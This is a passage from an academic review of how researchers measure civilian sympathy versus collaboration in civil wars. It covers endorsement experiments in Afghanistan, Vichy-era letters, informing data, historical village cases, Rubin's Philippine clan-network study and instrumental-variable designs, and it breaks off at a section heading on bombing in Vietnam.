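In an endorsement experiment, researchers infer support for a group from how its endorsement changes a policy's popularity. Suppose villagers are randomly divided into three groups and asked to rate a plan to reform prisons out of 5. The first group hears only the plan and rates it at 3.2 on average. The second is told that the Taliban proposed it and rates it at 3.6. The third is told that foreign forces proposed it and rates it at 2.9. The Taliban's endorsement raised the average rating by 0.4 and the foreign forces' endorsement lowered it by 0.3, without anyone having to say what they think of either.

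Lyall and colleagues used this method in the Pashtun heartland of the Taliban insurgency. In January and February 2011, interviewers questioned 2,754 men in 204 villages about four proposals: prison reform, direct elections for district councils, changes to the election commission and a stronger anti-corruption office. Each man had an equal chance of hearing the proposals attributed to no one, to the Taliban or to "foreign forces", meaning ISAF, the NATO-led coalition supporting the Afghan government. The researchers chose these policies because both sides had endorsed similar reforms and Afghans were divided about them.

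They combined the four answers in a statistical model that separates how much a man likes reform in general from how much he likes the sponsor. The model measures support in standard deviations of opinion about reform, so a man whose support for the Taliban is 1 favours the proposals by one standard deviation more when the Taliban is named as their sponsor.

The main purpose was to find out how harm by each side affects support. Interviewers asked each man directly whether either side had harmed him or his family in the past year, counting property damage as well as injury. Thirty-seven percent reported harm by ISAF and 33 percent reported harm by the Taliban. Men whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Men whom the Taliban had harmed supported the Taliban slightly less, but did not support ISAF more. Harm by ISAF increased support for the Taliban by 0.42 standard deviations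 more than harm by the Taliban increased support for ISAF, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.81. This difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain.

Lyall and colleagues attribute this to bias in favour of one's own group. People tend to blame circumstances for harm by their own side and bad character for harm by outsiders. Compensation also seemed to matter. Among men whom ISAF had harmed and later approached, usually to offer compensation, the harm had almost no net effect on support for either side. But ISAF had approached only 16 percent of those who reported harm, and it may have avoided the angriest villages. The Taliban had approached more than 60 percent of those it had harmed.

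Sympathy could also have influenced whom people blamed. In its own records, ISAF attributed 89 percent of the incidents in which civilians were killed or wounded in 2010 to the Taliban, yet slightly more of the men reported harm by ISAF than by the Taliban. ISAF's count left out property damage, which explains part of the discrepancy. Some villagers may also have blamed ISAF for Taliban bombs because they thought there would have been none if the foreigners had stayed away. If Taliban supporters were especially likely to think this way, their sympathies would have produced some of the reported harm. When the researchers instead used military records of violence near each village, they found no consistent relationship with support, so the result depends on the men's own accounts.

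Lyall and colleagues found only modest evidence that territorial control, as rated by ISAF, explained which side people favoured. ISAF rated nine of the 21 districts in the survey as Taliban-controlled, nine as contested and three as under the government or friendly local forces. Support for the Taliban was strong in Uruzgan province, although ISAF considered it generally under government or local control. Lashkar Gah, the capital of Helmand province, fits the view that control produces support. Most of the province favoured the Taliban, but support for ISAF was high in the city after an offensive in late 2010 drove Taliban fighters out.

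This is a weak test of whether control changes sympathy, because only three districts were on the government side. It does not test Kalyvas's Proposition 1, which is about collaboration and defection. People in Uruzgan could have favoured the Taliban and still obeyed whoever held the nearest road.

Endorsement experiments do not remove fear entirely. Nobody can tell a man's opinion of the Taliban from his rating of one proposal, because they don't know how he would have rated it without the Taliban's name. But if neighbours are listening, he may still think it wiser to praise anything the Taliban proposes. If men do this more often in Taliban-held villages, measured sympathy will again be higher where the Taliban has control.

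The sponsor's name might also change what people think the policy will achieve. A villager who dislikes foreign soldiers might still welcome their prison plan because he expects them to pay for it. The units of the results are also hard to interpret. The Afghan survey showed that 162 of the 204 villages leaned towards the Taliban, but not what percentage of people in any village supported the group.

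*Comparing and Combining List and Endorsement Experiments* (Blair, Imai and Lyall 2014) found that the two methods could give similar results in Afghanistan. Both could still be wrong in the same direction if frightened people try to please the interviewer in both. A better check is to compare survey answers with a real vote. According to PoliSciData's summary of Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), indirect methods came closer to an official election result than direct questions did, and endorsement experiments were among the most accurate. But that election did not take place during a war, when respondents have much more to fear.

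### Letters opened by the Vichy censors

Private writing might seem a better guide to opinion than any survey. In December 1943, the Vichy authorities in the Montpellier region of southern France opened 4,352 letters that mentioned acts Vichy classed as terrorism. Kalyvas reports that 3,976 of them were hostile to the Resistance and 142 were sympathetic. He notes that this contradicted what observers had assumed about opinion in occupied France.

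Such records are rare. The polls that official bodies ran under Vichy do not seem to have been mainly about politics, according to *Les enquêtes sociales sous Vichy* (2014). The letter writers were also writing to friends and relatives, so they had no interviewer to please.

They may have worried about the censor, though. *The Vichy Espionage Revelations* (2024), drawing on the work of the historian Antoine Lefébure, reports that the regime opened 24 million letters between 1940 and 1944 and used them against political opponents and Jews. Anyone who suspected this could safely condemn an attack in a letter but took a serious risk by praising one. Sympathisers could protect themselves by writing about something else, and their letters would then be missing from the set.

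The ratio of hostile to sympathetic letters was 28 to 1. If the region had contained equal numbers of opponents and sympathizers of the Resistance, opponents would have had to be 28 times as likely to mention the attacks and give their opinion. This is possible, because one side had much more at stake than the other. The letters show that many people disliked the attacks, but not what share of the population did.

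People who disliked the attacks did not necessarily support Vichy. A shopkeeper might have wanted the Germans gone and still have been furious with local fighters whose bomb could get hostages shot. Vichy's leaders did not think they were popular. *Les sondages clandestins de la Résistance* (Grémy 2016) quotes Pierre Laval, the head of the Vichy government, as saying privately in November 1942 that 80 or 90 percent of the French were with General de Gaulle. Laval was guessing, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his own unpopularity.

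Grémy also describes secret opinion polls that a Resistance group ran between April and August 1944. Its members worked their questions into ordinary conversation, so the 354 to 456 people in each poll did not know they were being polled. They had no reason to fear a pollster, but they could still fear the person they were talking to. The pollsters also seem to have questioned mostly people they knew, and more than half of the respondents probably lived in cities. The samples may therefore have leaned towards the Resistance, while the letters probably leaned against it.

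### Tips, weapons and promises to report bombs

If researchers could measure sympathy and collaboration separately in the same place, they could compare how each responds to a change in control. Suppose a garrison arrives, the number of people informing for the army doubles, and list experiments estimate sympathy for the government at 30 percent both before and after. The garrison would appear to have increased collaboration without changing sympathy.

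Many studies do not separate what civilians want from what they do. Blair and Imai (2013) complain that some researchers define supportive attitudes and collaboration as almost the same thing. Lyall and colleagues suggest that what people say in public should predict open acts such as joining a militia, since neighbours can punish anyone whose conduct does not match their words. Private views should predict secret acts such as informing. If they are right, sympathy should affect whether people give tips more than whether they pay taxes or attend rallies.

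Tips to the army are therefore a particularly useful measure, but for a long time researchers could rarely study them because armies kept the records secret. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) uses declassified records from Iraq, and *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations* (Wright and colleagues, 2025) uses tips from Afghanistan. Both papers use the tips mainly to study what makes civilians inform.

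The number of tips depends on both how much there is to report and how willing people are to report it. Imagine two districts with 10,000 adults each. In a contested district, 500 people see insurgents or their weapons in a given month and 10 percent of them inform, which produces 50 tips. In a district under firm government control, only 50 people see anything and 60 percent of them inform, which produces 30. A researcher who only counted tips would conclude that people help the government less where its control is firmer, even though people there who have something to report are six times as likely to inform.

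Opportunity varies in other ways too. Fewer than half of the men in the Afghan survey had a mobile phone they could use to inform discreetly. An army that patrols a district every day gives people more chances to pass on information than one that never visits. Some tips are false, and people give others to settle private quarrels or earn a reward. An army's records also leave out what civilians tell the insurgents, so a village that informs on both sides looks loyal.

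The timing of tips can still be informative. In an account of rural Colombia that Matanock and García-Sánchez quote, no peasant would talk to the soldiers when they first arrived. The soldiers kept patrolling, helped with the harvest and joined in community activities. People began to trust them, and then to give them pieces of paper with names and the places where guerrillas had hidden supplies and weapons. The army arrived before the tips began, but it stayed and behaved well at the same time, so either its continued presence or its good conduct could have persuaded people to inform.

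Armies can also count the weapons that civilians turn in. People can make up a rumour more easily than they can produce a rifle, and they lose something valuable when they hand one over. But the count depends on how many weapons people had to begin with, so a village that never had any cannot turn any in, however much it favours the government. If the army pays for weapons, people may sell it broken ones and keep the working ones. If it is searching houses, they may give up a rifle to avoid arrest.

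Surveys can avoid the problem of unequal opportunity by asking everyone what they would do. Condra and Wright, in *Civilians, Control, and Collaboration during Civil Conflict*, used quarterly nationwide surveys from 2013 to 2015 that asked Afghans whether they would report a roadside bomb to the government, which even people who had never seen a bomb could answer. But people can say yes without having to follow through, and in a government-held town "yes" is the safe answer, so this measure has the same weakness as any direct question. A roadside bomb is also an unusual thing to report because it can kill any passerby, so someone might report it to protect their children and still refuse to say who planted it.

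Lyall, Shiraito and Imai, in *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing*, used an endorsement experiment to try to reduce falsification. They asked 2,700 people in 100 Afghan villages about a programme that encouraged civilians to give information by telephone or at nearby bases, and varied whether its spokesmen were Tajik, Pashtun or from ISAF. Support for the programme depended partly on whether the spokesman shared the respondent's ethnicity. This method protects respondents better than asking whether they would inform, and avoids the ethical problem of tracking real informers, whom insurgents might kill. But it measures only attitudes towards informing. Someone may approve of the programme and never call because the insurgents are in the next street, and a study of collaboration needs to detect that effect of control.

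## Historical cases and village comparisons

If control produces collaboration, people in a place that changes hands should soon start helping its new rulers, whatever they thought of them before. Historians and journalists have described this in many wars. But armies choose which places to attack, and residents can influence who wins, so a change of rulers is rarely independent of local opinion.

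### Places that changed hands

Punta Dumalag, a village in the Davao area of the Philippines, was a communist stronghold for about a decade. Communist organisers arrived in the late 1970s and set up a secret council that acted as a shadow government, and most villagers took an active part in the insurgency. By early 1988 the rebels had abandoned the village, and an anticommunist vigilante group called Alsa Masa ruled it. The writer Gregg Jones, whose account appears in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, visited a few months later. The most committed villagers had fled, and most of those who remained professed allegiance to Alsa Masa. Communist supporters in Davao suggested that the villagers were secretly unhappy, but Jones concluded that even if this was true, they seemed to have adjusted.

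The takeover probably changed what the villagers said more than what they wanted, since a few months is a short time for most of a village to abandon a cause it had served for ten years, and praising Alsa Masa to a stranger was safe. Jones's account does not show whether anyone informed on the rebels. But the villagers may have turned against the rebels before the takeover. In Quezon province, a commander of the New People's Army (NPA), the communists' armed wing, admitted that vigilante groups had grown partly because his own side taxed people too heavily and mistreated some of them. If the same thing happened in Punta Dumalag, the rebels lost control there partly because they had already lost support.

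The people of Peru's Ene Valley changed sides twice in about three years. Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group, took the valley in 1988 and guarded its entrance and exit, and the residents "joined" the insurgents. When the army began to retake the valley in 1991, the same peasants joined local militias and fought Shining Path. Unchanging sympathies could explain one of these switches but not both. Flight is also less likely to explain the pattern here than in Punta Dumalag, because the insurgents' guards made it hard to leave.

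But sympathies may have changed in between. Shining Path's punishments grew crueller as the war went on. By 1990 most Peruvian villagers also realised that the army was not about to collapse, despite an insurgent organiser's promise in 1982 that it would. The valley's residents may have wanted to be rid of Shining Path long before the soldiers came, and waited until it was safe to act. In that case, sympathy gave them a reason to fight and control determined when they changed sides.

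*A Theory of Irregular War I* summarises Louis Wiesner's review of surveys and other research, which found that resentful peasants in South Vietnam's refugee camps sympathised with the Vietcong but mostly collaborated with the government. Many American officials criticised forced evacuation because it created this resentment and brought Vietcong supporters and some organisers into government territory. Yet the Vietcong sometimes bombed the camps, which suggests that they got little use from their sympathisers there.

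Relocation did not always work this way. In Mozambique, the Portuguese colonial authorities moved peasants into guarded villages, but some residents stayed in contact with the guerrillas. Even members of the village militias gave the guerrillas food, information and occasionally guns. John Cann, writing about Portugal's African wars, concluded that moving people whom the insurgents had already won over was pointless and generally backfired. Refugee camps often lay on the edges of towns, where guerrillas would have found residents harder to reach than in a rural settlement. If that explains the difference, Portuguese control of the guarded villages was incomplete, and the case fits Kalyvas's theory. But this defence of the theory would be circular if the only evidence of incomplete control were that people defected.

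Collaboration can also end when an army leaves. In 1941 a senior political officer in the Chinese Communist army observed that when its troops left an area, resistance work stopped, the peasants' morale plummeted, and local party organisations became openly hostile to the military leadership. The officer may have been arguing for more troops. But party members were among the people most likely to have acted from conviction, so their reaction counts against the idea that sympathy alone was enough to sustain collaboration.

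A Pakistani officer who fought in Bangladesh in 1971 recalled that the people seemed to be with his troops while they were present, but welcomed the rebels "with full warmth" when the troops withdrew. He took this as a habit of siding with the winner. But the people may have preferred the rebels all along and only pretended to be friendly to his troops, which would have looked the same to him.

### Prewar loyalties and the wartime map

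Old election returns can help test whether armed groups simply gained control where they were already popular. In the Peloponnese, in southern Greece, the right tended to be stronger in the mountains, and the left and centre-left in the plains and towns. The Second World War reversed this pattern. The Security Battalions were Greek units that collaborated with the German occupiers against the left-wing resistance. In June 1944 a British officer reported that they had lost their popularity in the mountains, but that people in coastal areas and large towns considered them the lesser evil.

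The prewar and postwar elections showed the same pattern, which suggests that the reversal was temporary and that the war changed which side people helped without permanently changing their politics. However, the comparison is between areas rather than individuals, and a committed left-wing minority in each mountain village might have been enough to sustain the guerrillas.

Reports from the civil war that followed support the view that many people in the Peloponnese helped a side they disliked. In May 1947 the Greek gendarmerie described a large block of nationalists in Laconia who were ready to help suppress the communist guerrillas but lacked the means, and who were giving up because the government was weak. The next month a British diplomat wrote that people in an essentially anti-communist area were in a mood to surrender to the communists for lack of a better alternative. Both sources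 were on the government's side and had reason to believe that anyone helping the guerrillas did so from fear. But they also blamed the government's own weakness, which purely self-serving sources would not have done.

Western France in the 1790s offers a closer comparison, because officials recorded the allegiance of individual villages. The historian Roger Dupuy compared the allegiances of villages in the department of Ille-et-Vilaine, as listed by the revolutionary authorities in July 1795 during the Vendée War, with the preferences the villages had expressed between 1789 and 1792. The local military balance and a village's position predicted its wartime allegiance better than its earlier preferences did. When the counterrevolutionary rebels took control of the countryside, all the neutral villages and many staunchly republican ones went over to them.

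The officials who compiled the list may have exaggerated the danger to get more troops. In their entry for Bais, a commune they praised for its patriotism, they warned that it would turn counterrevolutionary "if additional forces are not sent in". They also predicted that its patriots would have to abandon their homes. If they did, Bais would have changed sides partly because its republicans had left.

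Other examples show that a group can do well where it had little support before a war, but they do not explain why. In the French department of Lot, communist candidates won only 4,183 of 30,293 votes in 1936, about 14 percent, yet communist guerrillas were very successful there during the German occupation. The vote may understate communist support, because the party had no candidate in one of the three constituencies. A farmer could also join communists to fight the Germans without wanting communism. In El Salvador, the insurgency of the 1980s did not take hold in the western departments where peasants had rebelled in large numbers in 1932. The army's massacre after that revolt may have killed the people most likely to rebel and frightened later generations, so the absence of a second revolt does not mean that people there were content.

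Events in the Greek town of Edessa are more telling. It was a known leftist stronghold, but when communist guerrillas attacked it during the civil war, the residents did not help them, and the government troops never faced a threat from behind, even though sympathisers had an unusually good opportunity to act. They may have doubted that the guerrillas could hold the town, in which case control still mattered through their expectations about who would have it.

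The anthropologist Carmelo Lisón-Tolosana studied a Spanish town that the Nationalists had occupied, where the number of people neglecting their Easter duties fell from 302 to 58 in a year. He treated religious observance as a sign of support for the Nationalists. The Church supported them, so going to church was an easy and public way to show loyalty. The Nationalists also drafted all the young men, whatever their families' politics, and sent them to fight the Republic.

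Kalyvas notes that the zone a Spanish town ended up in was largely an accident. That makes it less likely that this town came under Nationalist rule because its people supported the Nationalists. But the fall of 244 could include people who were dead, in hiding or at the front as well as people who had started going to church. Research by Laia Balcells, which Kalyvas summarises, makes this a serious possibility. She found that in Spain the first round of violence against civilians was worst where the rival political camps had been close to equal before the war. Lisón-Tolosana's town had been deeply divided, so one would expect many killings there.

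Matching names between 1936 and 1937 would largely explain the change. If 200 of the 302 people from 1936 appeared among the observant in 1937, most of the change would be due to compliance or conversion, whereas if only 50 did, most would be due to death and absence. Neither result would show what the new churchgoers believed, although the next generation's united support for the Nationalists suggests that outward conformity eventually became sincere.

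### What the choice of cases could hide

Kalyvas took most of the examples in *A Theory of Irregular War I* from other people's histories, memoirs and journalism, and offers some of them only to show that his argument is plausible. Nobody has compiled a list of all the places that changed hands in these wars, so there is no way to know how often people kept helping the side that had lost control.

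Writers are more likely to describe a village that changed dramatically than one where little changed. Suppose 200 villages change hands. In 100 of them most people switch sides, and in the other 100 they do not. If writers describe 20 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second, the published record will contain 20 villages where most people switched and 2 where they did not. A reader would conclude that most people switch sides in about 91 percent of such villages, when the true figure is 50 percent.

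Kalyvas looked for at least one kind of exception, government militiamen who secretly helped rebels. He found reports of them from Mozambique, Chechnya and Colombia, as well as a Berber village in Algeria that took weapons from the French and then joined the independence movement. He was surprised by how rare such cases seemed. They may really be rare, but militiamen who succeeded in keeping their help secret would also have left few records.

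Historical cases also leave out failed takeovers. Suppose an army tries to occupy 50 friendly villages and 50 hostile ones. With local help, it holds 40 of the friendly villages, but it holds only 10 of the hostile ones. If everyone in the 50 villages it holds then collaborates, a historian who studies only those villages will find that collaboration followed control every time. Control may well have caused the collaboration in the 10 hostile villages. But the other 40 were friendly from the start, and the historian would miss how much that had helped the army hold them.

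Even a complete list would depend on what historians call a takeover. If soldiers occupy a village but residents keep hiding guerrillas, a historian will probably call the village contested. This definition excludes the cases in which control fails to produce collaboration, as does a control rating that already counts civilians' behaviour.

### Rubin's study of the Philippines

Researchers can avoid hand-picking cases by studying every village for which there are data, including those where nothing notable happened. Rubin (2018) did this in *Rebel Territorial Control, Governance, and Political Accountability in Civil War* to find out why the communist New People's Army (NPA) in the Philippines controlled some poor, remote villages but not similar ones.

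In his explanation, a close-knit village is more worth controlling because it can give rebels more help. But its families can also bargain together, offering to help if the rebels protect them and settle disputes fairly, and threatening to resist if they do not.

A village that can act together can demand more from rebels when the government offers a better alternative. Where the government provides almost nothing, even modest rebel services are an improvement, so the rebels can gain well-organised help by providing little. Where the government runs decent clinics and courts, the village can threaten to side with the government, and the rebels may decide that the village isn't worth the resources needed to match those services. Rubin therefore predicted that a village's capacity to act together would make rebel control more likely where state services were poor and less likely where they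 were good.

For rebel control, he used yearly assessments by the Philippine armed forces from 2011 to 2014. Intelligence officers placed each village in one of four categories:

- "Unaffected" villages had no communist presence.
- "Threatened" villages had organisers who were just starting out, or armed men who were little more than extortionists.
- "Less-influenced" villages had communist-led organisations for ordinary residents, but weaker party or militia participation.
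- "Influenced" villages had a revolutionary council, such organisations and an armed militia.

Rubin counted a village as rebel-controlled if officers had placed it in either of the last two categories in at least one year. The rebels were weak by then. Only 1,568 of the 37,852 villages assessed, about 4 percent, met his definition, whereas in the mid-1980s the rebels had controlled or influenced about 20 percent of the population. The yearly count fell from 1,152 in 2011 to 564 in 2014.

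He measured the capacity to act together using Filipino surnames in a government census of households from 2008 to 2010. In 1849 the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, had local officials assign each family in a municipality its own surname to help him keep track of taxes. Filipinos also carry a second family name, which is their mother's or, for married women, their father's. Each household head's full name therefore records a marriage between two families, and the names in a village census show which families have intermarried.

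A computer program sorted the families into clans that mostly married among themselves. Rubin then used a statistic called modularity, which is the share of marriages within clans minus the share expected if people married at random. Suppose a village has two clans of four families each and eight marriages, and that half of the marriages would fall within a clan by chance. If all eight marriages are within clans, modularity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If two of the eight are between clans, it is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Rubin reversed the sign, so villages with lower modularity score higher on what he called "bridging". He reasoned that people with relatives in both clans build trust between the clans and often settle their disputes.

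He measured state services using the government's 2005 rating of each municipality, which covered areas including health, education, electricity, justice and public safety. The main analysis included 12,472 villages in 569 municipalities, nearly all in poor areas, because the census had recorded every household only where estimated poverty was above 50 percent. It adjusted for each village's number of families, poverty rate, terrain ruggedness, and distance from dense forest and the provincial capital.

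The statistical model lets the effect of bridging change with the quality of services. If B is bridging and G is the government's rating, the effect of one more unit of B on the log-odds of rebel control is:

τ + κG

Here τ is the effect of bridging when G is zero, and κ is the change in that effect per unit of G. Rubin's theory requires κ to be negative. As an illustration with invented values, let τ = 0.2 and κ = −0.4, with both variables measured in standard deviations from their averages. In a village with a 4 percent chance of rebel control, one more unit of bridging would raise that chance to 7.1 percent if services were one standard deviation below average, but lower it to 3.3 percent if they were one standard deviation above. The effect would be zero at G = 0.5.

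Consistent with the theory, Rubin concluded that a community's capacity to act together increases rebel control where the state neglects people, but deters it as state services improve. He found similar results when he compared villages within the same province, and when he used a larger sample but mapped only the marriages of poor households.

### Capacity and sympathy

Bridging measures whether people can act together, which Rubin describes as a matter of civilians' capabilities as opposed to their interests. Equally sympathetic villages can differ greatly in how much help they give, like the two hamlets with different networks described earlier. Suppose the clans in a well-organised village have agreed to feed a rebel unit in return for protection. If the government then opens a good clinic there, the clans can jointly demand more from the rebels or turn to the army, even if nobody's sympathies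 have changed.

Rubin's interviews include examples of villages acting together in this way. Even where many residents had relatives in the NPA, communities had their own ways of making decisions and often reconsidered which side to work with. Some village elders said openly that they had fought for the NPA and had left peacefully when their community decided to change sides. An army colonel said the rebels studied a community before moving in, finding out which services it lacked, who was influential and who had grievances against the government. The colonel was describing an enemy's methods, but the account fits Rubin's view that the help rebels expect influences where they seek control.

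If that is right, the capacity to act together is a confounder, and the direction of the bias depends on state services. In neglected areas, it makes control appear to produce more collaboration than it does. Where services are good, it could make the effect of control look smaller than it is, because the rebels avoid the villages best able to organise help.

Rubin did not measure sympathy and used poverty only as a rough guide to which communities were likely to favour the rebels. Good services may make people like the government more, and well-organised villages may be better at acting on whatever they prefer. Organisation would then have opposite effects where services are poor and where they are good, even without any bargaining. The quantitative results cannot distinguish this explanation from one based on bargaining.

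Another difficulty is that army officers were more inclined to rate a village as rebel-influenced if residents rebuffed their attempts to make contacts there, although they also considered other evidence. Close-knit villages may be better both at refusing to talk when they resent the state and at cooperating when they value it. If so, part of Rubin's pattern could appear in the ratings even if bridging had no effect on where the rebels were.

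It is also unclear whether village unity or rebel control came first. The census predates the ratings, but in many villages the rebels had been strongest in the 1970s and 1980s. If their opponents fled then, the families left behind may have been more united, and the village may have been easier for the rebels to control later. Rubin replies that most displaced families return to protect their land, and that customs about which clans may marry change slowly. He accepts that this reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out.

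Rubin used interviews in 75 randomly chosen villages in eastern Mindanao partly to check this. He also used them to examine another explanation, that rebels prefer close-knit villages because threatening a few respected leaders is enough to make everyone obey. He concluded that the evidence favoured his own theory. But many elders were anxious not to seem to support the NPA, some confused recent events with those of decades earlier, and most lived in the centre of their village, where the rebels were less active. They were probably better witnesses to how their community made decisions than to what had first drawn the rebels there.

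### Information from places a group does not control

Kalyvas's theory implies that people will rarely inform on rebels where the rebels are strong, because informers have no protection. Several studies suggest that armies can still get information from such places. In an unpublished 2012 study of Vietnam that Kalyvas reviews, Rex Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government's selective violence, aimed at particular individuals, occurred disproportionately in contested and partly rebel-controlled areas, so the government could obtain intelligence even there.

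Douglass attributes collaboration to fear of indiscriminate attacks. Communities that provided more information suffered more selective violence but less indiscriminate violence. A village might therefore give up a few names in the hope of being spared bombs and shells. Power still produces collaboration in this account, but it is the power to destroy a village from a distance rather than the power to govern it. This weakens the link between collaboration and control without giving sympathy a larger role.

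These findings are consistent with Proposition 1. An army has few insurgents left to find in a village it already holds, so most of its targets will be elsewhere, even if people in those places seldom talk. But the findings mean that a map of control is a poor guide to where an army gets its information.

The information can come from defectors instead of civilians. In Vargas's study of Barrancabermeja, which Kalyvas reviews, the paramilitaries relied mainly on guerrillas who had changed sides. A defector already knows their old neighbourhood, so nobody who still lives there has to risk informing.

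Selective killings are unreliable evidence of civilian informing, because much of the violence did not begin with a neighbour's denunciation. The paramilitaries also killed people for reasons unrelated to helping the enemy, such as protecting their trade in stolen petrol or enforcing their rules of conduct. The guerrillas also killed selectively in areas where they had little control, and elsewhere relied more on kidnapping and seizing property.

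Control could still be the original source of a defector's information. In Vietnam, Vietcong organisers who worked where American and South Vietnamese forces were very active defected in large numbers and brought a great deal of information, while those in quieter areas did so less. An army that dominates one district may therefore learn from defectors about a neighbouring district it has never held.

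Ravi Bhavnani and colleagues found a similar pattern in the West Bank and Gaza, where Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. They attribute this to Israel's far greater power and the split between Fatah and Hamas. Kalyvas adds that long wars, frequent changes of control and city life can all extend a group's knowledge beyond the territory it rules. He suggests dropping his original assumption that information comes mainly from local civilians. That assumption is probably still reasonable for a short war among scattered villages, where an army has few other sources.

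### Who stays under a new ruler

Studies that compare a place before and after a takeover often assume that the same people live there throughout. In research on Mosul, the Iraqi city that Islamic State ruled from 2014 to 2017, Mara Revkin tested what happens when residents can leave. According to a summary published by The World, the group let people come and go during its first months in power. Three quarters of the population was still there after eight months, despite the group's reputation for cruelty.

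After Iraqi forces retook Mosul from Islamic State, Revkin surveyed people who had stayed throughout and people who had left and come back, and interviewed some from each group at length. Most of those who left had waited at least six months to see how Islamic State would govern. People who stayed were more likely than those who left to say that Islamic State's taxes and services were fairer than the Iraqi state's had been. One school administrator who stayed said that in the first six months Mosul "was the cleanest I had ever seen it".

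People who stayed did not necessarily approve of Islamic State. Almost everyone who left did so largely because they feared it, but many who stayed had also been afraid and thought that leaving would be more dangerous. So fear alone cannot explain who left, and people's experience of government also seems to have mattered.

If a quarter of the population leaves, their departure alone can raise a ruler's apparent popularity by at most a third, for example from 30 to 40 percent. A rise from 30 to 60 percent in a survey would need another explanation.

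Revkin's survey could not include people who had died or never returned, so it may have missed some of Islamic State's strongest opponents and some of its most loyal supporters. The answers were also retrospective, and people who stayed may have remembered the early months more favourably to justify their decision. But praising Islamic State after its defeat was risky, which makes the favourable comments more credible than they would have been under its rule.

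Some civilians who want to leave an armed group's territory cannot afford to. A Vietcong member in Long An province said that some middle and rich peasants disliked the communists, but would have to move to a government area if they opposed the Vietcong, and probably did not have enough money to live in Saigon. Many wealthier peasants in the Mekong Delta did leave, and the Vietcong redistributed their land. Their departure removed likely opponents, and the redistribution gave some of those who stayed a reason to support the Vietcong. A survey of the remaining villagers could not easily have separated the two effects.

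A government can drive its opponents out of a village just as effectively. While fighting Kurdish insurgents, Turkey armed the Guclu family in the village of Ugrak as a progovernment militia. Families who left said the Guclus had used their new police powers to take the best land and houses. Eventually only the Guclus remained, and the whole village was on the government's side.

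## Natural experiments and instrumental variables

Researchers usually cannot separate the reasons a village changed hands from what its people wanted. They therefore look for cases where something outside the village changed who controlled it. If chance or an unrelated decision strengthened the government in some villages but not in others, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and any difference in collaboration should come from the difference in control. Social scientists call this a natural experiment. The outside factor is an instrument if it shifts control and researchers use it to isolate the effect of control on collaboration.

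### How an instrument works

Suppose a colonial government built a road to a mine forty years before a civil war. During the war, the army can reach villages near the road more easily than villages further away. The government chose the route to reach the mine, so the villages near the road were no friendlier to the government to begin with.

On a scale from 0 to 1, government control averages 0.3 higher in villages near the road. The share of people who inform the army when they have seen insurgents is 0.15 higher there. If the road affects informing only by changing control, taking a village from no government control to full control would raise that share by 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points.

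This works even if informing also strengthens control. In the earlier two-equation example, control's true effect was 0.4, but comparing all the villages gave 0.72. If a road directly adds one unit of control in nearby villages, feedback brings the total increase in control to 1.25 units, and collaboration rises by 0.5 units. Dividing 0.5 by 1.25 gives the true effect, 0.4, because the feedback enlarges both differences in the same proportion.

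The calculation is wrong if the road affects informing in any way other than through control. For example, a villager near the road might take a bus to the market town and talk to the police there without the neighbours noticing. If the road raises informing by 0.06 for this reason, control accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.15 difference, and its true effect is 0.09 ÷ 0.3 = 0.3. The exclusion restriction is the requirement that an instrument affect the outcome only through the cause under study.

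The survey of informing would look the same whether or not the bus mattered, so researchers need other evidence to detect the problem. They could look at a stretch of the road that runs through districts the government would hold firmly even without the road. If people near the road still inform more than their neighbours there, it must be affecting them in some way other than through control.

If the instrument also affects support through channels other than control, even a small effect of this kind biases the estimate more when the instrument is weak. If the road raised control by 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same 0.06 effect on support through other channels would add 0.6 to the estimate instead of 0.2.

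Even a perfect instrument measures the effect of control only in places where the instrument changes who has control. The army would hold a suburb of the capital with or without the road, and it couldn't reach a village high in the mountains either way, so the estimate applies only to the villages in between. Control might affect informing much less in a long-standing insurgent stronghold.

### Terrain, bases and foreign sponsors

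Terrain may be a flawed instrument for control for two reasons. Mountains may shape people's attitudes as well as who controls them, and data from the Vietnam War suggest that armies treat people in rough country differently. In Kocher and colleagues' study of American bombing, hamlets on rougher ground or nearer an international border suffered more air attacks in September 1969 than other hamlets with the same recent control ratings. If bombing changes whom people help, terrain affects collaboration through bombing as well as through control. Kocher's team only adjusted for terrain, which is safer than using it as an instrument.

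Armies choose where to put their bases, but measuring distance only from barracks built long before the war would avoid part of that problem. But a base also provides jobs and buys food, which may make people nearby friendlier to the army. It may also have artillery, and villagers within range might obey the army for fear of shelling even if soldiers never patrol their village and the army therefore doesn't control it.

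Liu (2024) used a different instrument for rebel control, the distance from a neighbouring country that sponsors the rebels. Rebels can get weapons and shelter across the border, so they should find nearby areas easier to hold. Kikuta and colleagues call Liu's work a crucial exception in a literature that has mostly neglected the causes of control. However, Liu studies long-term political development as the outcome, so the study does not estimate the effect of control on wartime collaboration.

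Using Liu's instrument to study collaboration would require stronger assumptions. People near the border may have relatives on the other side, listen to the sponsor's radio stations or earn their living from smuggling. Any of these could make them more willing to help the rebels at a given level of rebel control.

Kikuta and colleagues object more generally that any instrument that changes an armed group's military strength may violate the exclusion restriction, even if the instrument is as good as random. In their model of bargaining between armed groups, greater strength gives a group more territory, but it also changes whether the group does better by fighting its rival or by sharing control and killing suspected informers. If rebels are stronger near their sponsor, distance from the sponsor could affect their violence against civilians in ways that don't depend on how much territory they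 hold.

The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. With one set of values in their model, a weak group fights for full control, a somewhat stronger one shares control and kills suspects, and an even stronger one again fights for full control. A researcher would need to know how strong the group was to tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. Adjusting for military strength would not solve the problem, because the instrument affects strength. Kikuta's team recommend checking whether an instrument affects military strength before relying on it. They accept that the objection may not apply to Liu's study if military strength has no separate effect on long-term political development.

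Their model is about violence, but the objection also matters for collaboration. Villagers near the border might help the rebels because they expect the sponsor's army to invade, even though no rebels govern them yet. Almost anything that gives a group more control does so by making it stronger somewhere, so the objection applies to most instruments researchers are likely to find. It is weakest when an army moves soldiers from one village to another without changing its total number, because this should barely change people's expectations about who will win the war.

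### Bombing and later control in Vietnam

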